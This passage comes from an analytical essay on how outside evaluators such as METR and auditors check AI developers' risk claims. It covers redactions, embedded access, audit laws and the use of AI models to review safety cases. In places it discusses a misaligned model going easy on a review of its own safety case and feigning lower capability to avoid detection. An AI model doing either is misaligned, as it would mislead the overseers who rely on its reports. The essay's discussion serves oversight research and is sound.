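METR is funded by donations, so it does not need Anthropic's money, but it does need access. In the November assessment, it acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. This pressure would normally push an evaluator towards milder conclusions. But METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled was less reassuring than what the company had published in August, so a wish to please the company is unlikely to explain it.

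Another difficulty was that Anthropic redacted evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's approach to transparency, which it had published in October, allowed it to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

Some of the published evidence suggested a smaller change than METR concluded. For example, when METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, it estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times rather than 1.9. METR offered two explanations for the gap, but readers could not see how the hidden evidence bore on either. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but readers who accept that stronger case are trusting METR's judgement about evidence they have not seen.

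Mowshowitz also suggested the US Congress see the full version and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A legislature could protect commercial secrets while giving more people the chance to disagree with METR.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust that they made the right judgement calls. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because if they publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a thorough evaluator from a careless one, and a company can get away with choosing evaluators who are too friendly. METR's earlier reviews, which set out its disagreements one by one, are a better reason to trust its November judgement than its reputation is.

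### The terms since October

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

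Anthropic also gave up its veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it and METR agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

The November assessment came out after this announcement, but METR had started the work in August and Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. It is unclear how much more METR could have published under the narrower terms. A detailed estimate of algorithmic progress might fall into one of the agreed categories, so the effect of the new terms will depend on how Anthropic interprets them.

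Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected that comparison when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and isn't sufficiently independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubted that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

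The objection about authority is hard to answer. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. The social ties matter too, but they may be difficult to avoid for now, since few people outside AI companies know enough to challenge the companies' researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thought expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. An evaluator with no ties to the industry could still miss a problem if it had no experience of testing models.

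Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company admitted in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the people who run the contract will probably want to renew it. Pooled funding would weaken this incentive, because no single company could end an evaluator's income after a critical report.

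### Audits that the law requires

In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had not audited any company and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide "meaningful oversight". METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release a model.

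An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law with such a requirement. Many companies have also voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

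A legal duty solves part of the problem Gyges identified, because a developer can't cancel the whole exercise after a bad result, but it doesn't settle what an auditor should check. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the incidents it had to report, but a statement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" is much harder to audit. Cotra thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, and that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risks.

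If auditors check only what is easy to check, they could end up checking paper trails, as the railway auditors did. Readers who took a pass in such an audit as confirmation of the developer's safety argument would be too confident.

Auditors with access to the original test records could more usefully count how many tests a developer ran and compare that with how many it published. In the earlier example of ten published passes, a reader could then tell whether the chance of danger was closer to 0.04 percent or to 20 percent. Auditors could also look for missing survey answers like the one METR found, and they could do both tasks without having to decide how dangerous the model is.

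An annual audit will often come too late to affect a release. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026, so an annual audit would mostly cover models the company had already replaced. The findings could still improve the next risk report, and developers might keep better records if they expected an auditor to read them.

### Asking a model to review the argument

Human evaluators already use AI in their reviews. METR used tokens from Anthropic to analyse much of its data for the November assessment, presumably with Anthropic's models. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts. Someone who trusts a human evaluator may therefore also be trusting an AI model's work, which they can't repeat.

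Anthropic asked for a model's opinion more directly in its August 2026 risk report, which includes a review by Claude. One obvious advantage is speed, since a model can read a 186-page report in minutes and compare every figure in the summary with the section it came from. This check would probably have caught the wrong risk rating in the summary of the June system card before publication.

Claude's approval of a report about Claude is much weaker evidence. The same company trained the reviewer and the models under review in similar ways, so they may share blind spots. If the reviewer is misaligned, it may also have a reason to go easy on the report. Anthropic once argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it is. METR disagreed, because such a model might want to avoid detection while it waited for a better opportunity. METR's reasoning also applies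 to a model that reviews the case for its own safety.

This problem affects an AI reviewer's objections less. If Claude points out that a survey's lowest answer covers everything from zero to 50 percent, a person can confirm this by looking at the survey, whether or not the model was honest or well informed. But if Claude finds nothing wrong, a person can check that verdict only by doing the review again. Developers should therefore use AI reviewers to generate objections and give little weight to their approval.

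Too many objections can also be a problem. Suppose a safety case has 200 steps, four of which contain a serious error, and a model flags 90 percent of the faulty steps and 10 percent of the sound ones. It will raise about 23 objections, and only three or four will be correct. Human reviewers who check the first dozen and find nothing may stop taking the rest seriously, much as auditors did when a data tool gave frequent false alarms. The model would save them a lot of reading only if they checked all 23 flagged steps, which is still far fewer than 200.

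Running more copies of the model adds less than it seems to. Barrett and colleagues' 50 simulated experts, for instance, all ran on one small language model. If each panel member's estimate is equally noisy and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, the panel's average is only as accurate as this number of independent experts:

> effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, a panel of 50 is equivalent to about two independent reviewers, and a panel of 1,000 to no more than two. An executive who hears that "50 experts agreed" will probably think the evidence is much stronger than that. Asking models from several companies would help if their errors were less alike, but giving one model fifty different job titles may barely change its errors. A panel can still be useful for suggesting which doubts to investigate first.

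AI reviewers may also favour longer documents, as human reviewers do. Researchers who use language models to grade text have repeatedly found that the models tend to favour longer answers. If a developer kept revising a safety case until a model approved of it, the case might grow longer and more persuasive to the model while the evidence stayed the same. A simple test would be to give the model two versions of a case, one padded with restated results, and see whether the padded version scored higher.

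Developers could test an AI reviewer's accuracy by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many it finds. Realistic errors are hard to choose, and finding obvious ones proves little, as METR said of the planted faults in Anthropic's 2025 trials. Similarly, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on METR's own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. A fair test would need subtler errors, such as a survey summary that counts a missing answer as a "no".
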